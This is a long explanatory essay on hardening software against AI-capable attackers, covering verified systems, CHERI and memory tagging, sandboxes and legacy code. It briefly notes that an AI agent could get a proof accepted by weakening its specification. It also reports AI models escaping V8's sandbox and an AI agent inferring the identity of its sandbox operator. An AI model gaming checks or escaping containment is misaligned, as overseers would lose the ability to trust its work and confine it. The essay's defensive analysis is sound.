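DARPA tested this idea on real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Researchers first worked on a hobbyist's quadcopter, and Boeing engineers then applied the methods to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. A red team of professional penetration testers attacked both.

The red team broke into the helicopter's original software within an hour and could have crashed the aircraft or sent it anywhere. In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues blame configuration and memory problems in components from outside suppliers.

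The engineers did not verify all the software. They put seL4 on the mission computer, which communicates with the ground, and divided the programs there into isolated partitions. They rewrote the critical programs in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux in its own partition because everyone expected it to have flaws. The separate flight computer kept an unverified commercial operating system. The team accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

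The red team had the design documents, models, source code and binaries, and Fisher adds in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that its members sat in on design meetings. DARPA's *HACMS* says that the team had six weeks to attack the rebuilt helicopter from outside, and failed. DARPA then gave the team access to the camera partition, where it could run its own programs with full administrator rights, but it could not break out of the partition.

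The last test took place in flight, with test pilots on board. A rigged USB device released a virus meant to spread from the data-logging software to the rest of the mission computer. Another attack used malicious code in the camera software to try to divert the helicopter into simulated restricted airspace. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the attacks took over some subsystems but did not affect the safe operation of the aircraft.

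The test that began with access to the camera partition is much stronger evidence than the six weeks from outside. An attacker normally needs a working exploit to get that far, but DARPA provided the access. The isolation therefore did not depend on the camera software being hard to break into, which makes it a barrier rather than friction.

It is less clear how much of the success came from the proofs. The engineers introduced partitions, a safer language, authenticated messages and a verified kernel during the same programme, and nobody attacked a version with the same partitions on an unverified kernel. The attackers were also people who had a few weeks, and current models could search for longer. DARPA writes that its hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition. The red team's verdict that the aircraft resisted "most forms of attack" is easier to defend, because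 *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* concedes that the tools cannot yet prove that the whole system is secure.

The designers excluded some attacks from the start. They assumed that an authorised user may give any order, including one that destroys the aircraft, and that they could do little against an attacker who had taken over such a user's identity. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) notes that the guarantee for incoming commands covered only malformed messages. It would not stop an attacker with stolen credentials from sending well-formed ones.

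### Bugs in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) is the most systematic search for bugs in verified software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several machines using protocols that are notoriously easy to get wrong.

| Where the bug was | Bugs |
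|---|---:|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| The protocols themselves | 0 |

The absence of protocol bugs is impressive, because the researchers spent more than eight months looking specifically for them, and mature unverified systems have many. The proofs therefore worked as intended. But nine of the eleven bugs in the connecting code could crash or hang a server, and users would hardly care that the proofs did not cover that code.

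One of the eleven was an injection flaw that would have been useful to an attacker. Verdi's core logic had a machine-checked proof, but its server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands without checking whether a client had put these characters inside a command's arguments. A client could therefore hide a second command inside the first.

The flaw in IronFleet's specification resembled the hole in `Copy`. Networks sometimes deliver the same request twice, and IronFleet had code to discard the duplicate. The researchers disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification never required duplicates to be discarded. If the request was a bank transfer, the altered program might have paid twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not count discarding duplicates as part of the guarantee.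 That is a fair defence of the proof, but anyone who built on IronFleet without reading the specification closely could have assumed the proof covered duplicates.

Two of the bugs in the verification tools were worse in principle, since they could lead the tools to accept incorrect programs.

These results don't conflict with seL4's clean record, which covers only verified code. Both suggest that attackers of verified systems should concentrate on the connecting code, specifications and helper tools. Defenders can do the same with less effort, because these parts usually came to only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing kit for them that detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

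### When the mathematics is wrong

Cryptographic code is well suited to verification because a published standard already defines what it should compute. A proof can establish that the program follows the standard exactly. But the standard is secure only if some mathematical problem is too hard for an attacker to solve, and cryptographers usually have no proof of that. They rely instead on many capable people having tried to solve the problem and failed.

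HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that resist attacks by quantum computers, and it had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Its security rests on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could use it to attack the scheme, but nobody knew whether such a symmetry could be found efficiently.

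Claude Mythos Preview found a faster way to recover secret keys in HAWK. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in lattices. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break, but they would have to double in size to regain their intended strength. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the finding, according to The Hacker News (2026).

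An attacker could have recovered the key just as easily from a perfectly verified implementation of HAWK that computed signatures exactly as the designers intended, because the attack did not exploit a bug in any program.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its withdrawal is how a standards competition should work. Anthropic's other main result, against the widely used cipher AES, applied only to a weakened version with 7 of its 10 rounds. But experts' failure to find an attack in two years used to be a fairly good reason to think that nobody would find one soon, and the HAWK case makes it a weaker reason.

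### Proofs written by AI

The same mathematical ability can reduce the work needed to produce proofs. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days. In October Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents directed by company staff took 24 days. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

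Results for software are older and more modest. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write programs that provably meet given formal specifications. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust code, and 27% in Lean. The scores don't rank the languages, because each set contained different tasks, although Dafny's solver does automate more of the proof than Lean's tools do. On the narrower task of completing proofs for existing Dafny programs, the best score had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. These were all small exercises, and the models were from 2025. A system that can formalize 15,000 pages of group theory would presumably do much better.

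Researchers have since turned to larger programs. *KVerus* (2026) is about generating proofs for Rust code at scale. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) uses AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel for teaching. Concurrent separation logic is a method for reasoning about programs that run at the same time, as verifying a multicore kernel requires.

One reason formal verification suits mathematics is that everyone agrees on what to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, and a checker can confirm that a proof establishes exactly that statement. The correct behaviour of a web browser can't be stated so briefly. Somebody has to decide what the browser should do in thousands of situations, and if they decide wrongly, the proof will only show that the browser meets a faulty specification.

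An AI agent that writes both the specification and the code increases this risk. It can get a proof accepted by weakening the specification, on purpose or by accident, and the checker cannot detect this.

The other reason is that software, unlike a mathematical theorem, keeps changing after it has been verified, and those changes can break the proof. Even a small change can create a lot of work, as seL4's single-use permissions show. This obstacle will probably shrink faster than the first. Repairing a broken proof is tedious but has a clear test of success, which suits an AI agent, and a mistake in the repair only wastes time because the checker rejects it.

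### Verified software in use

Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine is the most relevant deployed example for data centres. AWS describes it as the part of its hypervisor that keeps customers' virtual machines apart from each other and from Amazon's operators. It controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can reach. Amazon wrote it in Rust and planned for verification from the start. The announcement, *Nitro Isolation Engine*, reports about 260,000 lines of models and proofs in Isabelle/HOL. PLDI's tutorial description, *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, says they establish that the engine meets its specification and isolates virtual machines.

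A proof of this kind guarantees much more than Rust does. The Firecracker flaw came from assuming that a queue's size stays fixed. In a verified program, the developers would have to state that assumption, and the checker would reject the proof until they showed that no guest could change the size.

Amazon calls Nitro a formally verified hypervisor, but the proof covers only its isolation engine. That is a sensible component to verify because it keeps customers' machines separate, though flaws in the rest of the hypervisor could still stop a customer's machine or cause other problems. The engine is available on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor.

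Signal, the encrypted messaging service, illustrates the difference between a verified design and verified code. A proof already shows that the design of its protocol stops an attacker who steals the key for one session from reading past or future messages. Signal Shot, a project by the Beneficial AI Foundation, aims to use Lean to verify the Rust code that implements the protocol, according to Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026).

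Verified cryptography has reached ordinary users through Firefox, which has adopted code from the HACL* library. HACL*'s proofs show that the code is memory-safe and matches each algorithm's mathematical definition. They also show that its branches and memory accesses do not depend on secret data, which removes the most common timing leaks. Verifying the individual algorithms would not have prevented the wolfSSL forgeries, because the flaw was in how wolfSSL combined them.

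The miTLS library goes further, with a proof that covers the whole protocol for secure web connections. Few people use it after ten years of development, partly because programs written for OpenSSL would need rewriting to work with it.

### Whether the specification becomes the bottleneck

Galois, which develops verification tools and took part in HACMS, thinks AI removes the main obstacle to formal verification. *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, its essay on the subject, argues that the methods have existed for decades, but most software has not used them because writing proofs took expert labour. If models can do that labour, the essay argues, owners can verify memory isolation, access control and cryptographic boundaries before release, and a proof becomes "the last patch you need". Galois proposes to start with benchmarks for AI-written proofs, then unify the existing tools and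 apply them to critical systems, including AI infrastructure.

The essay on the economics of verification is more skeptical. It predicts that AI will speed up verification by a factor of 3 to 10 over the next few years. Even with a tenfold speedup, verifying a program of 100,000 lines would take 200 person-years. The speedup estimate draws on competition mathematics and studies of programmers' productivity, and after the formalizations of 2026 it looks too low for the proofs themselves. The essay's other objection, that "we need to know what we want" however good the tools become, is harder to answer.

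seL4's records allow a rough calculation of how much this matters. The team spent about 7 person-months on formal specifications and 11 person-years, or 132 person-months, on the proofs specific to the kernel. Suppose AI made the proofs a hundred times cheaper and did nothing for the specifications. The total would fall from 139 person-months to about 8.3, which is 17 times cheaper instead of 100, and the specifications would account for 84% of what remained. They would be the bottleneck, but a kernel's correctness proof in well under a person-year would still be a remarkable bargain.

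The kernel's designers wrote its specification while they were designing it, so 7 months is probably optimistic for an old program whose developers have left. Specifications also contain mistakes. The essay cites a 2024 study that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an Amazon encryption library. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, notes that formal specifications are rarely complete and that production code departs from them.

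AI can also help write specifications, but nothing checks a specification as strictly as a proof checker checks a proof. In *VERINA* (2025), Ye, Yan and colleagues asked models to write Lean specifications for short programs, and the best model got about half of them right. Newer models are surely better at this. They are also good at noticing when code does something its author can't have intended, which a commenter on LWN's article described as finding bugs in the specification. A team could have one model write the specification and others attack it, much as Fonseca and colleagues removed code from IronFleet to see whether the proof would still pass. Runtime Verification, which sells such work, argues that writing a specification is useful in itself because it forces a team to name every person and component the system trusts.

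Galois's case is therefore strongest where the rule is short, stable and easy for outsiders to judge. "No virtual machine can read another's memory" is such a rule, and it stays the same when the software inside the virtual machines changes. A browser or a hospital's records system has no comparable rule for its behaviour as a whole. Verifying the layer that confines such programs looks far more achievable than verifying the programs themselves. The protection this gives depends on what the layer lets each program reach.

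## Capabilities and sandboxes: limiting what an intruder can reach

Most operating systems decide what a program may reach based on which user is running it. Each file has an access list of the users who may read or change it. When a program tries to open a file by name, the system checks whether the program's user is on the list. An image viewer that Alice starts can therefore open any file Alice can, including her private keys, even though it needs only one picture. An intruder who takes over the viewer gets the same access.

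A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants a stated right to use it. If the viewer holds only a capability to read one picture, it can't read any other file. The system doesn't need to look up Alice's rights, because whoever holds the token has the permission.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* makes the classic argument for capabilities from an incident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler there and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler the right to write in its own directory, where it recorded usage statistics, but that directory also held the billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the system let the compiler overwrite the records because it had the right to change that file.

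Hardy found it hard to say which line of code was wrong. The compiler could have rejected that one file name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and some customers had good reasons to send output to other people's directories. The rule for opening a file kept growing, and Hardy's last written version contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. He traced the problem to the fact that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company. A file name doesn't indicate which authority the compiler should use to open the file.

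With capabilities, Tymshare would have given the compiler a token for the statistics file, and the customer would have passed it another for the debugging output. The customer would have had no token for the billing file and so could not have passed one. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems and access-list systems are fundamentally different. Capabilities don't prevent every mistake, because a compiler with both tokens could still write debugging output over the statistics.

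Unix-like systems already have something close to a capability. When a program opens a file, the kernel returns a number, called a file descriptor, which the program uses for later reads and writes. As UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy* explains, a process can't gain access to a file by guessing a number. It has to inherit the descriptor or receive it from another process. But an ordinary Unix process can also open files by name, using all its user's rights, and a sandbox has to take that ability away.

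### An image decoder with two handles

Image decoders are good candidates for a sandbox because they process complicated files from strangers. Suppose a messaging app starts a new decoder for each picture and gives it two handles, one to read the compressed picture and one to write pixels to a fixed-size block of memory. The decoder can't open files by name, use the network or start other programs. An attacker then sends a malicious picture and gains complete control of the decoder.

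The attacker still can't read the user's messages or send anything to another machine. But they can make the decoder return a different picture from the one it received, which might be serious if the pictures are medical scans. They can also keep the decoder running until the app stops it. The app starts a new decoder for each picture because an attacker who controlled a reused one could read and alter the pictures that came later.

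An attacker who has taken over the decoder can escape the sandbox in two ways. One is to write output that exploits a flaw in the app, so the app should treat the decoder's pixels as untrusted data. The other is to exploit a flaw in the kernel. Because the kernel enforces the limits on the decoder, an attacker who controls it can bypass those limits without any handles.

### CHERI: capabilities in the processor

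Researchers at the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI developed CHERI, which applies the same idea to every pointer inside a program. A pointer is a memory address that a program stores so it can find data later. On an ordinary processor, a pointer is only a number, and a program can reach different memory by changing it. CHERI replaces the pointer with a capability. RISC-V International (2024) describes CHERI in a draft standard for RISC-V, an open family of processor designs.

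On a 64-bit machine, the new pointer takes up 128 bits, half for the address and half for bounds, permissions and a type. The hardware also keeps one more bit, the validity tag, where programs can't write to it directly.

Suppose the login program requests a 16-byte buffer. The memory allocator has a capability for a larger region and gives the program a narrower one that covers addresses 1000 to 1015 and permits reading and writing. When the program tries to write a seventeenth character at address 1016, the processor checks that the capability's tag is set, that it permits writing and that the address is within its bounds. The last check fails, so the processor raises an exception instead of writing.

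An attacker can't get past this by repairing the pointer. Programs can shrink a capability's bounds or remove permissions, but trying to extend either clears the tag. Overwriting any part of a stored capability with ordinary data also clears the tag, and the processor can't use a capability without a tag. All valid capabilities are derived from a few that the machine creates at start-up. The protection doesn't rely on a secret number that an attacker could guess or leak.

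The protection depends on how software sets the bounds. If the password buffer and the login record are two fields of one 24-byte structure, the capability normally covers the whole structure, and the overflow succeeds. CHERI can put bounds around individual fields, but this requires more changes to the program. Kernel code also sometimes calculates bounds from a user-supplied length, so an attacker who controls that length could obtain bounds that are too wide.

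Bounds don't stop a use after free either, because the old pointer still has a valid tag. CHERI systems can hold released memory in quarantine, search the program's memory for pointers to it and clear their tags before reusing it, but these searches take time. *CHERI-D* (2026) adds an identifier to each object instead, and reports an average slowdown of 1.6% on a set of integer benchmarks, compared with 13.3% and 5.8% for two earlier schemes. The advantage depends heavily on the program. On the database SQLite, the slowdown was 6% with the new scheme and 7% with the slower of the two earlier ones.

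### How many past flaws CHERI would have stopped

Joly, ElSherei and Amar (2020), in *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, examined all the memory-safety flaws reported to Microsoft in 2019. They concluded that CHERI, combined with other mitigations, would have reliably stopped at least two thirds of them. If memory errors made up about 70% of Microsoft's flaws, that is a little under half of the total. Joly and colleagues also wrote working exploits for programs on a CHERI system, and found that it needed more protection against use-after-free errors and type confusion.

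Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) separates the effect of bounds checking from that of use-after-free protection. *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does the same for 439 flaws in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels.

| Flaws studied | Stopped without use-after-free protection | Stopped with it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Microsoft, 2019 | about 43% | almost 70% |
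| Linux and FreeBSD kernels | 35% | 61% |
| Linux device drivers only | 38% | 70% |

For kernels, the lower figure is the realistic one at present. CheriBSD, the CHERI version of FreeBSD, has no use-after-free protection in its kernel, and Li and colleagues say it isn't clear that a practical scheme is possible. Kernels allocate and release memory so often that the searches could slow them badly. But the flaws CHERI does stop include the most severe ones, which let an attacker read or write memory freely.

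Li and colleagues estimate that Rust would have stopped 84% of the driver flaws, more than CHERI's 70%, but the drivers would have to be rewritten. The two also work well together, because CHERI's checks apply to C libraries and unsafe code, where Rust's compiler can't help.

All these figures come from people reading old flaw reports and judging what would have happened. A similar study of desktop software found that CHERI would have substantially mitigated 73.8% of past advisories and patches, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem* (2021). In the underlying report by Capabilities Ltd (2021), a company that works on CHERI, the share was 91% for X11, which draws windows on the screen, but 43% for the KDE desktop programs. None of the studies tested CHERI against attackers who knew about it and chose their flaws accordingly.

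### Porting and speed on Morello

Porting a program to CHERI requires far fewer changes than rewriting it in a new language. Capabilities Ltd changed roughly 1,600 of about 6 million lines of desktop code (0.026%) in three staff-months. Jenkinson (2024) gives figures of 0.10–0.25% of lines changed for web servers and databases, and 1–2% for kernels and language engines such as V8. Li and colleagues report that converting the FreeBSD kernel to full use of capabilities took seven months.

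Most changes involve code that treats a pointer as a plain number. For example, the Redis database used a pointer to its first command-line argument to overwrite the arguments after it. That works on ordinary hardware because the arguments are next to each other in memory, but CHERI blocks it.

A program that needs few changes to compile for CHERI may still not be fully protected. The web server nginx needed changes to only 118 of its 140,000 lines, but Jenkinson notes that its memory allocators need further work before each piece of memory has tight bounds. A program may also depend on libraries that nobody has ported. Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, could not move MySQL to CHERI because OpenSSL had no suitable version.

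Most speed measurements come from Morello, a prototype processor and board that Arm built for CHERI research. CTSRD-CHERI's *Initial results*, from the project that develops CHERI, reports that Morello ran a standard set of integer benchmarks 28% slower with CHERI than without. Much of this slowdown was specific to the prototype. CTSRD-CHERI's *Dynamic performance* explains that Arm had only a year to add CHERI to an existing design, and that the processor was bad at predicting jumps between pieces of code with different bounds. Compiling programs to avoid this problem cut the slowdown to 15%, and two changes to the processor, tested on reprogrammable hardware, reduced it to 5.7%. The researchers estimate that an optimised chip would have a slowdown of 2–3%.

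The 5.7% is a measurement and deserves more weight than the 2–3%, which is a projection by CHERI's own developers. Neither includes the overhead of use-after-free protection. Benchmarks of this kind may also understate CHERI's overhead. Meignan--Masson and colleagues found slowdowns of about 20–60% for most databases on Morello, although Redis lost only 5%. Better chips should reduce these slowdowns, but pointers will still be twice as long and fill up the processor's cache sooner. Grisenthwaite (2022) of Arm expected an overhead of 0–5%, with more for programs that use many pointers, but the database results suggest it could be much higher.

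### CHERI chips in 2026

The first commercial design is for small devices. In March, CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), written by a co-founder of SCI Semiconductor, announced that the company had made a microcontroller called ICENI. It runs at up to 250 MHz and has hardware support for use-after-free protection. In September SCI raised £5 million and had orders worth more than £2 million, according to Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M as Its Memory-Safe Chip Goes From Concept to* (2026). A chip like this could control a pump or a cooling system, but it is far too small to run a server.

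Larger chips are further away. *CHERI Adoption Programme* (Finney, 2026), a UK government-funded study, lists the shortage of chips, including any that can run Linux, as the first obstacle to adoption, followed by standardisation and supply chains. *CVA6 CHERI Performance* (Woodruff, 2026) describes an open-source processor core that implements the draft RISC-V standard and can boot Linux, CheriBSD and seL4. A manufacturer would still have to turn such a core into a competitive server chip, which usually takes years. RISC-V International also still classes the draft's hypervisor support as experimental, and cloud servers need a hypervisor.

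### Memory tagging

Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) also protects existing C code, and owners can buy it now. It divides memory into 16-byte pieces and gives each piece a tag from 0 to 15. Pointers carry a tag in bits that the address doesn't need. On each access the processor compares the two tags, and a mismatch stops the program. Apple uses an extended version, called Memory Integrity Enforcement, in the iPhone 17 and in Macs with the M5 chip. Wallach adds that Apple's hardware also guards against speculation attacks, which could help an attacker discover the tags.

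With only 16 tag values, some memory will share a tag by chance. In the version of Redis that Meignan--Masson and colleagues adapted, memory in use has a tag from 1 to 15 and released memory has tag 0. Neighbouring allocations always have different tags, so an overflow into the next allocation always stops the program. But an attacker who can make a pointer jump to a distant allocation has a 1 in 15 chance of finding a matching tag. If the server restarts after every crash and assigns new tags, the probability that at least one of 30 attempts will succeed is 1 − (14/15)³⁰, or about 87%. The failed attempts would also cause a long series of crashes, which an alert owner should notice.

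An attacker with a second flaw that reveals the tags doesn't have to guess them. Judged by what else an attacker would need, tagging is strong friction, whereas CHERI's bounds are a barrier. Tagging also can't detect an overflow from one field of a structure into another, because both fields are in the same allocation and share a tag.

Tagging is much easier to adopt, though. Meignan--Masson and colleagues changed about 60 of MySQL's 4 million lines, mainly in its memory allocator, and lost at most 6% of its speed on a commercially available server. Across the databases, the slowdown was around 10% or less, mostly on writes, because the processor had to fetch the existing tag before each one. These percentages and the ones for CHERI come from different machines, each compared with its own unprotected performance, so the gap partly reflects Morello's immaturity.

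### What an intruder must defeat to leave a sandbox

CHERI and tagging make it harder to take over the image decoder. A sandbox limits the damage if someone takes it over anyway. Sandboxes differ most in which software an intruder has to defeat to escape.

| Sandbox | What the intruder must defeat | Code that must work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Process in Capsicum | The operating-system kernel, or another process that trusts its output | The whole FreeBSD kernel |
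| WebAssembly module | The program that runs it, or a function it may call | Varies with the program that runs it |
| Container | The host's kernel, or the software that sets up containers | The Linux kernel, from a source of over 40 million lines |
| Small virtual machine | The monitor or the hypervisor | The monitor, the hypervisor and often a Linux kernel beneath them |
| Program on seL4 | The kernel, or an assumption behind its proofs | About 10,000 lines, plus the hardware |

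FreeBSD's Capsicum feature closely matches the decoder example. A process opens what it needs and then enters a mode in which the kernel no longer lets it open anything by name. It can then use only the file descriptors it has, and the program that passed them to it can restrict each one, for instance to reading. But the process still makes requests to the full kernel, and a memory error in the kernel could defeat the restrictions.

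WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that browsers and some servers run. A module can access only its own block of memory and call only the functions its host supplies. A C program compiled to WebAssembly can still overflow a buffer and corrupt its own data, but the damage stays inside the block unless the host has a flaw. Hosts are hard to write correctly because they have to translate modules into fast machine code. Chrome's V8 engine does this for both WebAssembly and JavaScript, and Mythos Preview repeatedly got past V8's own sandbox.

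A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but it shares the host's kernel. It depends on less code than the 40 million lines that Li and colleagues give for Linux, because about 70% of a modern kernel is device drivers and any one machine uses only a few of them. But a container can still usually make hundreds of different kinds of request to the kernel, and a flaw in handling any of them might let an intruder out.

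In a virtual machine, the program makes those requests to its own kernel. An intruder who takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine and can attack only the hypervisor and a few simulated devices. Small monitors such as Firecracker leave out most of the devices found in an ordinary virtual machine, so there is less code that could contain flaws. The flaw that Anthropic reported in Firecracker was in the code for the remaining devices.

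seL4 has by far the smallest trusted base, and its kernel uses capabilities for everything, including memory and messages. Its proofs show that the kernel respects the capabilities that programs hold, but they can't show that an engineer handed out the right ones. If a camera program received a capability for the flight controls, seL4 would enforce it faithfully.

### How real sandboxes have failed

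Attackers have escaped every common kind of sandbox. In March 2025 Google fixed CVE-2025-2783, a flaw in Chrome on Windows that spies had already used to escape the browser's sandbox. The sandbox's rules worked, but a trusted part of the browser had given the confined process too much authority by passing it a handle it should not have had.

Container escapes often resemble Hardy's compiler, in that a program with extensive rights acts on instructions from somebody who has few. In the runc flaw, a malicious image used a misleading link to make a privileged program write to the host's files. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors, had a similar problem in 2025 (CVE-2025-23266). A privileged set-up step applied a setting from the container image, so the image's author could run code on the host with administrator rights. The set-up programs would have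 been less dangerous if they had held capabilities only for the container's own files.

Publicly known hypervisor failures are less common, but they do occur. In March 2025 Broadcom patched three flaws in its VMware products that attackers were already exploiting. One was a memory error that let an administrator inside a virtual machine take over the host process running that machine. Another let an attacker move from that process into the host's kernel.

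These cases don't give a failure rate, because nobody publishes how many attackers tried and gave up. They suggest that the code that sets up a sandbox and passes things in and out of it is at least as dangerous as the sandboxing mechanism itself. In March 2026 AISI introduced the first benchmark that systematically tests whether AI agents can break out of containers. There is less evidence about hypervisors, because AISI had to switch off hypervisor isolation in Zero Energy.

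### The arithmetic of layers

Owners can put one sandbox inside another. Suppose the decoder runs in a process sandbox, inside a container, inside a virtual machine, and an attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of getting through each. If the failures are independent, the chance of getting through all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

These failures are not independent, because the kernel inside the virtual machine enforces both the process sandbox and the container. If the 1 in 10 chance for each is the chance that the attacker can exploit a flaw in that kernel, the same flaw defeats both. The attacker then needs only that flaw and a way through the hypervisor, so the chance of getting through all three layers is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100.

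Shared firmware increases the risk. Many servers have a management controller, a small separate computer that can restart the machine and replace its software regardless of the hypervisor. If the attacker has a 2% chance of taking over the controller from elsewhere on the network, the total risk rises from 1% to about 3% (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01).

Permissions can matter more than either. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that someone left a password in the container that can control the whole cluster. An intruder who finds it can log in without escaping from anything. The intruder's chance of success is now 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03, or about 8%. These values are invented, but each of the added risks is ordinary, and together they make the chance of success about 80 times what the simple multiplication suggested.

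A sandbox can also contain more information than its owner realises. AISI reported in April 2026 that an AI agent in one of its sandboxes had identified AISI by name and inferred who one of its operators was, despite countermeasures.

Even barriers with no code in common can fail together if the same attacker is good at defeating all of them. Suppose nine attackers in ten have a 1% chance against each of three barriers, and the tenth has a 91% chance. The average is still 10% per barrier, but a randomly chosen attacker has about a 7.5% chance of getting through all three, nearly all of it from the tenth attacker. AI makes this correlation more likely, since a model that can find a flaw in a kernel can also search the hypervisor. Grisenthwaite points out that compartments force attackers to find and exploit more vulnerabilities. This helps much less against an attacker who has the resources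 to look for all of them at once.

Adding a fourth sandbox that relies on the same kernel would leave the 8% almost unchanged. Removing the password would lower it to 3%, and then cutting the management controller off from the network would lower it to 1%. After that, the hypervisor and the kernel are the parts most worth replacing with something smaller or verified.

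## How fast existing software and infrastructure can be converted

Replacing a kernel or hypervisor with a smaller or verified one is a large job, and most machines also run a lot of other old software. Whether hardening can protect existing infrastructure in time depends on how much of this code there is, how much of it attackers can reach, and how quickly owners can replace it.

### The size of the task

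Nobody has counted all the C and C++ in use. More than half of critical open-source projects use memory-unsafe languages, according to an FBI and CISA finding cited by Cybersecurity Dive. Linux alone has about 40 million lines of code, and most routers, firewalls and industrial controllers also run C code.

Programs in safer languages often depend on C as well. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) mentions an urgent effort in late October to fix two critical flaws that AI had helped find in a language used by about 70% of websites. The language is PHP, and although its programmers never manage memory themselves, the interpreter that runs their programs is a large C program.

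Wallach cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of code would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. At that price, rewriting Linux would cost $40 billion. Owners don't need to convert everything, though, because attackers can reach some code more easily than other code.

Wallach's top priority is parsers, which turn bytes from outside into data that a program can use. A parser is often the first code to handle an attacker's input, and he says hand-written parsers are "(arguably)" the source of 80% of catalogued flaws in C and C++. He lists 21 flaws even in software for JSON, a text format whose grammar fits on one page. At least one was in a Rust package. He collected the list with an AI model, which he warns can make mistakes. The 80% is a guess, but if it is roughly right and parsers make up a tenth of the code, converting them first would bring most of the benefit for a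 tenth of the work.

### New code first

Google (2024) argues that most old code can stay as it is. Flaws are concentrated in new and recently changed code because people gradually find and fix the ones in older code. A team that writes its new components in a memory-safe language adds far fewer memory errors, and ordinary maintenance reduces the number of existing ones.

Google simulated a codebase that doubles in size every six years and in which flaws last two and a half years on average. The developers take ten years to switch their new code to memory-safe languages and leave the old code alone except for bug fixes. By the end, the codebase has more unsafe code than at the start but far fewer memory errors. Android's memory errors fell in much the same way, although most of its code was still unsafe in 2024.

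This strategy works best for software that grows quickly. Choosing a different language for new code makes no difference to a controller whose program hasn't changed since 2009. New code also has to work smoothly with the old, which is why Google gave the Rust Foundation $1 million to improve how Rust works with C++.

### How long flaws survive

The evidence for this decline comes largely from *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* by Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), who collected 5,914 vulnerabilities with known fixes from 11 C and C++ projects. For most of these vulnerabilities, they estimated when the flaw entered the code by checking when programmers had last changed the lines around the fix. An estimate for a single flaw can be wrong by years, but an average over 100 flaws should be accurate to within about six months.

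The lifetimes fit an exponential distribution well, so the share of flaws left after time *t* is about 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is the half-life. Across all the projects, the average lifetime was 1,501 days and the half-life was 1,041 days. If a program has 1,000 flaws and its developers stop adding new ones, about 300 remain after five years, or 1,826 days (2^(−1826/1041) ≈ 0.30), and about 88 remain after ten years.

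The half-life varies a lot between projects. The last three columns apply the formula to the average lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured:

| Project | Average lifetime (days) | Half-life (days) | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chromium | 758 | 525 | 9% | 1% |
| Linux kernel | 1,733 | 1,201 | 35% | 12% |
| OpenSSL | 2,602 | 1,804 | 50% | 25% |
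| All 11 projects | 1,501 | 1,041 | 30% | 9% |

Google uses the same formula to estimate that five-year-old code has 3.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. With the shorter flaw lifetimes seen in Android and Chromium, the factor is 7.4. OpenSSL is much more worrying because half of its flaws would remain after five years, and it handles untrusted data on a huge number of machines.

### When AI searches old code

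Only flaws that somebody found and fixed have a measured lifetime, so the half-life describes how quickly people found those flaws and leaves out any they missed.

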